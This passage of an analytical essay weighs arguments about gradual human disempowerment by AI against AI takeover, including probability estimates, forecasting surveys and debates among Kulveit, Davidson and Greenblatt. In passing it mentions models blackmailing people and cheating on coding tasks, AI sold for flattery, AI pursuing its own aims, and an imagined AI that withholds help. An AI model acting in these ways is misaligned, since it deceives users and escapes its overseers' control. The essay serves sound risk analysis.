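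Zwetsloot and Dafoe linked the gap to who was doing the analysis. People worried about accidents looked to engineers, and people worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology. They thought social scientists and historians should join the analysis, because they study how bad outcomes occur without anyone wanting them. If the gap arose because such people were missing, hiring some would help more than estimating a probability.

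The idea of structural risk was also fairly new in 2019, so a complaint from that year is weak evidence that it is neglected today. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey, gives systemic risks their own section alongside misuse and misalignment. One survey can't show that structural risk now gets enough attention, and counts of grants and papers would be better evidence.

### Counting hazards one at a time

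Futerman's criticism is more directly about method. He describes a "simple" approach in which people treat existential risks as nearly independent, try to identify the biggest and look for the most promising way to reduce it. They use forecasts, toy models and step-by-step accounts of how something could kill everyone. His examples include Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which assigns a probability to each hazard, a summer fellowship that divided its researchers by hazard, and a conference app that let people list an interest in AI or nuclear security but had no category for systemic risk.

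Futerman prefers to split risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. For someone with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, proposed the same division and wrote existential risk as the product of the three. They argue that researchers focus on hazards that could destroy humanity directly and overlook weaknesses that would make many hazards worse. Disaster specialists also work this way. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 United Nations report that drew on a survey of experts about 302 hazards and identified ten with particular potential to escalate into a global catastrophe.

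Suppose five hazards each have a 0.2% chance of ending civilization this century, or about 1% in total. AI then damages trust in public institutions so badly that people respond worse to every crisis, and each of the five chances doubles. The total rises to about 2%, so the loss of trust has added as much risk as all five hazards posed before, but it would not appear on a list of hazards. If a funder asked how likely distrust was to end civilization by itself, the answer might be close to zero.

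The same technology can also reduce some hazards and increase others. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic but might also help a totalitarian government or expose another country's nuclear forces. A funder who looked only at pandemics would see the benefit but miss these risks.

Defenders of the standard approach can reply that it already accommodates such effects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Ord's concept of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond, even if it is not an existential risk itself. In the example, distrust is a risk factor worth one percentage point. Futerman answers that people tend to count a risk factor only if it leads to a recognized hazard in a step or two, and that this misses long cascades. He may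 be right about how people use the concept, but the example shows that a structural contribution can be given a number if someone is willing to estimate it.

Two of Futerman's own observations weaken the second premise, because they suggest that effective altruists sometimes take a risk seriously without a chain of steps. He mentions that Ord gives a probability of 1 in 30 to unforeseen risks created by people, for which nobody could lay out such a chain. He also notes that effective altruists accept tipping points and runaway feedback when they discuss advanced AI, although they are suspicious of such reasoning elsewhere.

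Treating hazards separately also has a practical use, because a list of hazards helps a foundation choose between projects. Futerman considers an approach that sets safe limits for society and tries to stay within them, but he concedes that it is very problematic for anyone who has to prioritize. Funders who find complex analysis hard to use may do so because it makes prioritizing difficult, rather than because it lacks a number.

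### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilization. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information begin rioting. Governments fail to cooperate, and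 regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Her scenario is easier to quantify than gradual disempowerment because it has a triggering event. A forecaster could estimate the chance of an attack on that scale and then the chance that a weakened society would fail to recover. Both estimates might be poor, but it is clear what they refer to.

Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons why researchers have kept social harms apart from existential risk. Early work on existential risk tended to model AI as an agent acting on its environment, which left out much of what concerned people who studied social harms. Some of those people also distrusted worldviews common among existential risk researchers, such as effective altruism. She argues that this separation can let risks build up unnoticed. Neither reason is about missing probabilities. She comes closer to the second premise in a note on the history of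 regulation, where she says that the heavily quantitative American approach of the 1960s to 1980s often struggles with risks that are hard to quantify.

She also considers the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to predict, which would make her model less useful. She replies that recognizing the complexity helps people decide what to monitor, such as early signs that several systems are weakening together. But she acknowledges that this monitoring still needs significant development and that researchers have yet to validate the models behind it. So a funder could take the risk seriously and still doubt that a grant would teach anyone much about it.

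Others may doubt that the collapse would be permanent, since past civilizations collapsed without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh responds that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection would help a crisis spread, but that doesn't explain why recovery would be impossible.

### Kulveit on shell games and flinches

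In *Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, writes about how people react to the argument. The essay draws on about a year and a half of conversations, many with people who had no trouble discussing other existential risks from AI.

Kulveit describes a shell game in which people keep moving the hard part of the problem to a different part of society. When he says that automation will weaken people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state might stop caring about its citizens, they say that culture and democratic institutions will protect them. When he says that culture might drift as well, they look for an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable by itself. He finds this especially common among specialists in one of these areas, who know their own system well and assume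 another will hold.

Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 30% chance of failing to protect human influence. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is only 2.7%. If they have a common cause, such as AI making people less necessary in all three, that chance could be as high as 30%. The true figure might be anywhere in between. People who trust in checks and balances may therefore be right, but they need a reason to think that one system would hold while the others were failing.

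Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which people follow the argument for a while and then turn to something more familiar. They may ask whether machines will really outcompete people at giving massages, or say he is retelling Christiano's story about systems that seek influence. Some alignment researchers say aligned AI will solve the problem later. He thinks this overlooks who will build that AI and whose interests it will serve, since companies and governments will already have changed by then.

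He suspects that incentives contribute. AI companies have little to gain from asking where their work leads if everything goes as planned, and many careers in AI safety depend on established ways of thinking about the risk. He guesses that fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously, and says that it is hard to win grants for research across so many disciplines. But he presents all this as a subjective account and ends by admitting that he doesn't know what is really going on.

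Readers of the essay gave less flattering explanations of their own behaviour. One said that people quickly dismiss new big theories about AI and civilization because time is limited and most such theories are bad. This reader had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and did not find it easy, despite knowing its authors. Another replied that the introduction takes ten minutes to read and could hardly be clearer. A third pointed out that even people who agree with a new idea usually have no time to work on it.

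Another commenter read only the summary because the scenario seemed unlikely to him. He expected AI to advance faster and power to be more concentrated, and thought alignment would be hard whatever goal people chose. On those assumptions, sudden misalignment would come first and gradual disempowerment would matter less. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has raised more detailed objections to the argument. Calling reasoned objections like these a flinch doesn't answer them.

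One comment supports something close to the second premise. The commenter thought that people consciously set aside gradual disempowerment because it was vaguer than other threats and offered less obvious work to do. He asked for detailed examples of how events might unfold, including what the state and democracy might look like in five years. He did not ask for a probability, which suggests that a good concrete story might attract more attention than a number would.

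### Whether numbers attract attention or follow it

The history of concern about AI takeover also counts against the second premise. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, warned in 2002 that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity if people gave it the wrong goals, and he published a book on the subject in 2014. Researchers had been working on the danger for years before 2021, when Carlsmith published the six premises that form its best-known probability chain. People may have become worried first and then done the work needed to produce an estimate. If so, gradual disempowerment lacks a number partly because it has been neglected, and supplying one would not necessarily end the neglect.

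An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give grantmakers the same description of gradual disempowerment, add a rough probability but no new evidence to half of the copies, and ask everyone to divide a budget. If the number led grantmakers to give more, that would support the second premise. If shortening the description raised the amount more than adding a number did, the effort of reading would be the better explanation. If the grantmakers who had studied the argument most closely still gave little, they probably disbelieved it. None of the writers discussed here reports such a test.

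### Whether the risk is large enough

Underweighting structural risk would do little harm if the risk were tiny. Mowshowitz makes the strongest claim about its size. He regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario if people solve alignment and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

His claim is conditional on reaching that stage. If there were a 50% chance of reaching it and a 60% chance of disempowerment once there, the overall chance would be 30%. Someone who expected misaligned AI to take over first might accept the 60% but put the chance of reaching that stage at only 10%, which would reduce the overall chance to 6%. Kulveit accepts that his scenario matters most if people do not rapidly lose control first, but adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely.

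Mowshowitz also thinks the six claims made by Kulveit and colleagues leave out an assumption. He proposes adding it as a seventh claim, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without control because those who insist on supervising them will lose to those who don't. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen misread the paper because Cowen expects people to own and therefore control every AI system. Cowen's reading is natural, and the risk is much smaller if owners can keep control without falling too far behind. At least some people would then still have power, although most might not.

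The fourth premise limits how strictly anyone can hold the first. People who call a risk substantial have already made a rough judgement about its probability, and they should be able to say whether they mean more than 1% or more than 10%. They can add, without contradicting themselves, that the figure is uncertain and that others will disagree with it. But if they insist that any probability would be meaningless here, they cannot show that the risk is large enough to deserve more money.

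## The case that a missing number reveals a weak argument

Skeptics can also argue that if gradual disempowerment were a serious risk, the people who worry about it should be able to say roughly how likely it is. On this view, their failure to give an estimate suggests that they have no precise claim to make, or that the risk would look small if they made one.

Critics of the argument rarely say that a missing number shows it is weak, and a simpler case makes their actual complaints easier to tell apart. Suppose a man warns his neighbour, who lives on a hill, that her house is going to flood. She might object that he can't tell her how likely this is, that he can't explain how the water would get up the hill, or that he treats every dry week as a sign that water is building up somewhere, so nothing could ever show that he was wrong. If he tells her that the chance is 5%, he answers the first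 objection but not the other two.

Most sceptics of gradual disempowerment object to the mechanism. They think Kulveit and colleagues have not explained how everybody would lose power, and a probability would not satisfy them.

### Davidson on who would still have power

Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this objection in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes after a couple of days' thinking. He has not heard a version of the argument that meets three conditions: it does not rely crucially on misaligned AI, it ends with everyone disempowered rather than with a few people in charge, and it is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI.

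Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages if AI does all the work. But some people will still own companies, land and computers, and if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to these owners. If AI systems do earn wages, people can quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If the wages still stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

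Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $60 billion and owners of capital receive $40 billion. After automation it produces $1 trillion, and the owners receive all of it. A family that owns a thousandth of the capital now gets $1 billion a year instead of $40 million, while a family that lived on wages gets nothing. People as a whole still receive all the income, but far fewer of them share it. Davidson considers this a dangerous concentration of power among humans, which is different from humanity losing power.

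He makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will decide what sells. Some products will exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does, but he expects their victims to visibly struggle and lose status, so others will copy the people who are flourishing.

He agrees that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he doesn't see why the leaders would lose power too. Only a few countries and companies would matter, and he thinks dozens of people would control them. If AI were aligned, truthful advisers could warn these people that they were heading for disaster.

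Davidson guesses that futures in which everyone loses power, even though people have solved technical alignment, are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This estimate leaves out futures in which AI is mildly misaligned and futures in which a small elite keeps control, and these make up much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The estimate is also relative, so someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is 5% would put the cases it does cover at 0.5%, and someone who thinks it is 30% would put them at 3%. Either figure might be large enough to justify some research.

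Davidson could make this guess without a detailed chain of premises because he had specified the outcome he meant.

### Whether people could respond later

Davidson also thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time people notice an AI takeover or a coup, it may be too late to stop it, and whoever is behind it will resist. A gradual process would give people time to study the problem as it developed, with help from much better AI than they have now. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong incentive to act.

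He adds that the necessary degree of misalignment may not last. His version of the threat is most distinctive when AI is misaligned enough to serve people badly but not enough to seek power. Companies could have millions of AI systems working on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they could make their successors better aligned, and the successors could improve on that. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, but the danger would then be the familiar one of AI seeking power. Davidson allows that the systems might neither sabotage the research nor care about helping, and that the problem could then persist.

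Waiting is less attractive if people lose the ability to respond as they lose influence. In the loop through jobs, taxes and politics, the workers, who have the most reason to slow automation, lose their leverage first. Owners and officials keep their power for longer and may be getting richer. They will have the strong incentive that Davidson describes only when they begin to lose power or expect to. His case for waiting therefore depends on whether owners and officials would see the danger early enough, and even if they did, the workers who had already lost out might not benefit.

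### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit answered in the comments on Davidson's post, and their disagreement was partly about the word "aligned". Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it would require misalignment if "aligned" means something much more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson replied that he would worry about gradual disempowerment much less than about power-seeking AI if the danger were confined to AI that met the lower standard.

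Kulveit also doubted that people could rely on income from capital. The state enforces both property rights and taxes, so people would depend on it more heavily. Davidson asked why this would be new, since the state already enforces property rights. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. This explains why people without wages would be more vulnerable, but not who would take their money or why.

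On culture, Kulveit objected that Davidson treated people's preferences as if they came from outside the system. Culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it may also influence the demand for it. He said that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money in India and Pakistan sometimes influence Elon Musk. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. But a company that owned them might care only about clicks, so human ownership would not guarantee that the culture was good for its audience.

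#### Kings and presidents

Kulveit replied that formal power over the state can become separate from real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks presidents and chief executives already serve their institutions as much as they control them. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up merely approving what the systems decide. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist that.

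One reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up powers after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. The reader thought this looked more like AI systems taking some countries by force and the rest surrendering.

The same reader saw a closer parallel in the writers who persuaded aristocrats that ordinary people should have more power. The French court read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it, because few writers who supported the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make engaging writing plentiful, so people who wanted humans to stay in control might compete successfully even if they funded only 1% of it. The history of monarchy shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it is weaker evidence that they would lose power without a fight.

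#### Does the feedback have to be harmful?

Another of the paper's authors complained that Davidson had examined the economy, culture and the state separately, when the paper's argument was that a failure in one could cause failures in the others. Davidson said he could not see why the three would not keep one another healthy, given that they start out serving people reasonably well.

This resembles Jedlička's objection that the paper leaves out stabilizing feedback. Voters with money, for example, can defend democratic institutions, which can then protect their money. The loss of the need for human labour would have to be strong enough to overcome whatever was keeping the system stable.

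The same author thought Davidson had set too high a standard by comparing gradual disempowerment with takeover and coups, since a danger can be worth considering even if it is less likely than those. Davidson accepted this and qualified his wording. A funder might use the lower standard to decide whether to fund the subject at all, but would still need the comparison to decide where to send the next grant.

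### Greenblatt on self-interest

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in discussions of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He assumes that developers can make an AI system serve the intentions of the person or organization it works for without making it much more expensive or less capable. He argues that shareholders, directors and politicians would then ask their AI systems whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, and would choose a different one if so. They would not need to cooperate with their rivals, because each would be acting out of self-interest.

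Kulveit thought this exaggerated how freely powerful people can act. He imagined someone asking a government-supervised AI how to avoid disempowerment. The AI says that the government needs massive reform, but that it can't help because destabilizing the government would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. The AI would be obeying its supervisors, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whose intentions it is supposed to serve.

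Another defender of the argument proposed a simple model with two teams, each made up of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected that if only the more powerful team survived, it would be Team A, and its humans would no longer be in control.

Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive and why B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. If alignment were solved, B's AI could seek power as effectively as A's and still let humans decide how to use the resources it gained in the long run. Keeping the humans alive would take only a tiny share of those resources.

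He also worked through a case in which alignment was not solved. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and it stops for a month to work on safety. B still wins the race only if it was more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the safety work has a 50% chance of succeeding, B wins with an aligned AI in 1/6 of cases. Without the stop, it would have won about half the time. Greenblatt regards this as a serious danger, but he attributes it to misalignment and does not think it fits the paper's description of gradual disempowerment.

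He identified a crucial disagreement about whether keeping AI aligned sets a team back once or every year. Suppose teams A and B start with equal power, and only B keeps its AI aligned. If B loses 2% of its power once and then keeps pace with A, it has 49.5% of the combined total. If it falls another 2% behind A every year, it has less than 12% after a century. Greenblatt's expectation that humans could remain in control is much more plausible if the loss happens only once.

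#### Everyone or nearly everyone

Greenblatt thought that some humans could keep control and cheaply support everyone else, but that a typical person should not find this reassuring. He and Davidson regard concentration of power as a serious danger. They disagree with Kulveit largely about whether the last few powerful people would lose control as well.

This helps explain how estimates can differ so much. One reader of the paper gave roughly a 40% chance to something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power with the loss of democracy, compared with 10% for direct takeover by scheming AI after safety measures. This reader and Davidson, who gave the ten-times estimate, could both be right, because the reader included concentration of power and Davidson counted it separately.

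For a funder, it also matters whether the same work would help in both cases. Greenblatt thinks that preventing a deliberate power grab requires substantially different measures from those Kulveit and colleagues propose. If he is right, a foundation that already funds work on AI-enabled coups could still be neglecting gradual disempowerment.

### Requests for one concrete scenario

Unconvinced readers often asked for a story. One wanted a simple, even exaggerated scenario in which every step seemed plausible. It should end with AI systems spreading through space to pursue values no human endorsed while the remaining people slowly starved, rather than with shareholders or dictators in charge. The reader wanted to know how shareholders lost their purchasing power, and why no politician won an election by promising to feed people before paying for more AI projects.

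This reader called such a story an existence proof, because one plausible example would show that the outcome was possible. A similar story about defending the world against out-of-control AI had already persuaded the reader that at least one bad outcome of that kind was vaguely plausible. One *Gradual Disempowerment* author replied that the paper had not said enough about how the process might make takeover more likely, which was a large part of his interest in it.

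Davidson also complained that the paper was not concrete enough, then tried to write a scenario himself. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Companies make money by selling AI that flatters people and encourages them to use it more. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AI deserves to replace humanity or that the distant future doesn't matter. The few who object use AI less and gradually lose influence.

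Countries cannot easily agree to stop. To trust a rival's AI, a country would need its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code, but the rival fears that the inspector would steal its secrets. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that spend more than 99% of the resources on their own aims, even though none of these systems has planned a takeover.

Davidson found the threat more convincing after this exercise than he had expected. He still thought such large cultural changes were unlikely, partly because radical change often happens as older generations die, and he assumed that people in this future would live much longer. He also expected power to be concentrated among fewer people, who could coordinate more easily.

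Davidson then tried a version of the story in which alignment is solved. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but choose not to sell it, because customers preferred flattery and an honest system would make the companies look bad. Eventually, even the companies' own leaders might come to trust their products. Davidson thought this version was coherent but did not consider it a large risk, because AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check its answers, and companies could still use honest systems internally.

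The scenario was missing partly for lack of effort, since one sceptic was able to write a coherent one in rough notes. Writing it left him somewhat more persuaded by the argument, although a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. His remaining doubts were about particular steps, which defenders can answer more usefully than a general charge of vagueness.

### Thorstad on the burden of argument

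David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that people who claim a higher risk need stronger arguments for it. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he applies this standard to Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord discusses laboratory accidents, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology. Thorstad accepts most of the facts but says they don't show that a pathogen could permanently ruin humanity's future. Because most experts are sceptical, he wants "especially detailed and strong arguments" from Ord.

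Ord gave a number, and Thorstad responded by demanding more of him. Kulveit and colleagues could not meet this demand just by putting the chance of gradual disempowerment at 3%, because they would still have to explain why it was that high.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. He said he meant that the claim was implausible, and that the disagreement mostly comes down to people's starting beliefs. This limits what the rule can settle. If one person finds it obvious that states will neglect citizens they don't need and another finds it absurd, they will also disagree about who has to provide the evidence.

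The same problem came up when Thorstad criticized a common argument about expected value. His blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Reflective Altruism, 2025) opens with the claim that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high. Thorstad objects to people inventing such probabilities for implausible claims instead of arguing for them. The philosopher he criticized replied that the figures were illustrative and that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible.

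#### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad sees a pattern among effective altruists that he calls "regression to the inscrutable", in which they "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks" (quoted in Pierson and Gibert). People study asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change and conclude that these are unlikely to end humanity. They then worry more about risks that are harder to study, such as those from future AI.

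Thorstad agrees that if existential risk is high this century, most of it must come from sources that are hard to study, but he does not accept that it is high. He thinks that as people rule out one danger after another, they should lower their estimate of total risk and become more doubtful about the dangers that remain.

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gives a more sympathetic explanation in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. Someone who first hears about a possible threat might reasonably give it a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. If they then came to understand it much better, there would be about a 90% chance that they would worry less. Risks that people can analyse therefore tend to drop in priority, while the others stay near 10% because nobody can rule them out.

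Suppose five dangers are each estimated at 10%, and research lowers the estimates for four of them to 0.1%. The fifth danger's share of the total rises from 20% to about 96%, even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Garfinkel thinks it can be rational to concentrate on such a risk while expecting that a clearer understanding would probably make it less worrying.

Thorstad could answer that the four false alarms are evidence about the fifth. If the original 10% was based on one real danger in ten that sounded this frightening, four more false alarms would make it one in fourteen, or about 7%. That justifies worrying somewhat less, but the fifth danger would still be by far the largest on the list. A much bigger reduction would require a much lower starting estimate or evidence about the fifth danger itself.

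Garfinkel was writing about misaligned AI and contrasted it with climate change. Takeover was the inscrutable risk in that comparison, although the argument for it now has a chain of premises that is unusually clear for an AI risk.

#### Thorstad's doubts about numbers

Thorstad does not think a missing probability counts against an argument. He told Pierson and Gibert that precise probabilities become less suitable as uncertainty grows, and that governments and companies often plan for the distant future without them. He also worries about authoritarian governments using AI, but says nobody needs to predict a million years of totalitarianism to take that seriously. On gradual disempowerment, he would demand the most evidence for the claim that people could never recover their influence, and might need much less to accept that some people could lose it.

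### Stories that nothing could disprove

The complaint that an argument cannot be disproved is clearest in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI systems trained with methods like today's would develop alien preferences and kill everyone. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, so that people cannot test it on earlier ones.

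Barnett and colleagues' main example is the behaviour of current models. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitism as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognizably human. They add that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI's good behaviour reveals little about its motives because its developers trained it to seem friendly. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, observing current systems can never refute it.

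One commenter on the essay answered that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones proves little. Logical arguments can still give reason to worry about them. This is a fair defence, but anyone who uses it has to rely more heavily on the reasoning, because they have given up checking it against weaker systems.

The essay is about sudden takeover, so it can't show that structural arguments are unusually weak. Takeover has the best-known probability chain, but arguments for it have attracted the same criticism as arguments for risks without one. Thorstad has also criticized takeover arguments, in three posts on Carlsmith's report. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in 2026 that some arguments for inevitable AI takeover were too vague to count as proof.

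Gradual disempowerment can become just as hard to disprove. In Critch's story, blocking one route leaves others open. If someone points to a well-functioning democracy, a defender can say its culture or economy will undermine it later. Kulveit accuses his critics of playing a shell game, but his supporters could play one too, by moving the problem from one institution to another.

Parts of the argument are easier to test. Suppose AI takes over much of the work in some countries, and the share of income going to workers falls sharply. If those governments keep responding to public opinion as much as comparable governments elsewhere, that would be evidence against the claim that states listen to people because they need their labour. One such result would not refute the whole argument, but several over a decade should make its supporters less confident. A slow process allows more tests like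 this than a sudden takeover, provided supporters say beforehand which results would change their minds.

### How much should a missing number lower the estimate?

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It compares how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true with how often it would appear if the claim were false. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

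Suppose there are 1,000 possible risks that all seem about as worrying as gradual disempowerment. Someone with a 10% credence that such a risk is serious expects 100 of them to be serious and 900 not to be. If 90% of the serious risks and 95% of the others lack an agreed number, that makes 90 serious risks and 855 others without one. The chance that a risk from this group is serious is 90 ÷ (90 + 855), or about 9.5%, so learning that the number is missing hardly changes the original 10% credence.

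Now suppose people usually agree on a number when a risk is serious, so that only 40% of serious risks lack one. The calculation becomes 40 ÷ (40 + 855), and the credence falls to about 4.5%.

| Chance that the number is missing if the risk is serious | Chance that it is missing if the risk is not serious | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 95% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 70% | 12.5% |

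The first two rows differ in how often a serious risk of this kind would lack an agreed number. People who choose 90% can point to the feedback between institutions, or to the difficulty *Dark Speculation* describes in specifying the possible outcomes. Both obstacles would remain however large the risk was.

People who choose 40% can reply that takeover is also unprecedented, yet Carlsmith estimated its probability. If a danger is serious, capable people should work on it, and some of them should find a way to quantify it. But there is no consensus on Carlsmith's estimate, and it followed years of work on the danger. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper only in 2025, so the lack of a comparable estimate for the danger they describe is not yet very informative. It would be more informative if many forecasters spent years on the problem and still could not say what they were estimating.

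Choosing 40% also implies that 60% of serious risks have an agreed number, compared with only 5% of the others. Someone who heard that experts had agreed on a number, without hearing what it was, should then raise their credence that a risk is serious from 10% to 57%. That seems far too much, because an agreed number often shows that a risk is small, as it does for asteroid impacts.

The last row of the table allows for this by assuming that people find an agreed number for 30% of the risks that are not serious. A missing number then raises the credence slightly, to 12.5%. This is Garfinkel's point in another form, since nobody has managed to rule out a risk that nobody can analyse.

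The starting credence can matter more than any of these choices. Thorstad has said that if he had to put a figure on total existential risk, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. Someone who started from 0.2% would end up with about 0.19% using the first row and 0.08% using the second. Their disagreement with someone who started from 10% would have little to do with the missing number.

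The complaints about numbers and mechanisms also overlap. If researchers cannot agree on how people would lose power, they are unlikely to agree on how probable it is. So if Davidson's objections have already persuaded someone to lower their estimate, the missing number should lower it little further, if at all.

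## How far probability estimates, chains and stories can be trusted

Carlsmith's 5% estimate gives AI takeover an advantage in attracting funding only if it deserves some trust. A foundation that concluded the figure was a guess would have little reason to prefer it to an argument without a number. Critics have examined many such estimates, including some from large panels of experts, and most of their doubts would apply equally to any new estimate for gradual disempowerment.

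### Reference classes, theories and guesses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these numbers. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar cases, by working the probability out from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. The first two ways resemble Knight's.

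Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that other unprecedented events differ from this one in degree. No country had left the euro by 2015, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from other international agreements.

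A theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as physics does for large asteroids. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

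That leaves judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They worry that people see a risk with a number as better established than one without, even when the number is a guess. If they are right, takeover gets an unfair advantage over gradual disempowerment, but they don't test whether people react this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts concerns governments in particular, and they agree that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A state that restricts the release of AI models takes money and freedom from some of its citizens, and it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A foundation spends its own money and forces nobody to do anything, so it may reasonably act on a judgement that would not justify a law.

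### What the forecasters estimated

Their main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), it brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The organizers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted one another's forecasts. The groups gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

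| Group | A quarter of the group gave less than | Median | A quarter of the group gave more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

An expert's estimate of 12% is at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the bottom of this range. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

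A newer survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a different event. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

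These can't be compared directly with the tournament's figures, because a catastrophe on this scale could leave most people alive. Gradual disempowerment would not count if people lost their influence but kept their lives. However, the same survey included a question much closer to gradual disempowerment. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters can evidently put a number on part of a structural argument once someone has defined the outcome, although that number is also a judgement.

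### Whether a good track record would help

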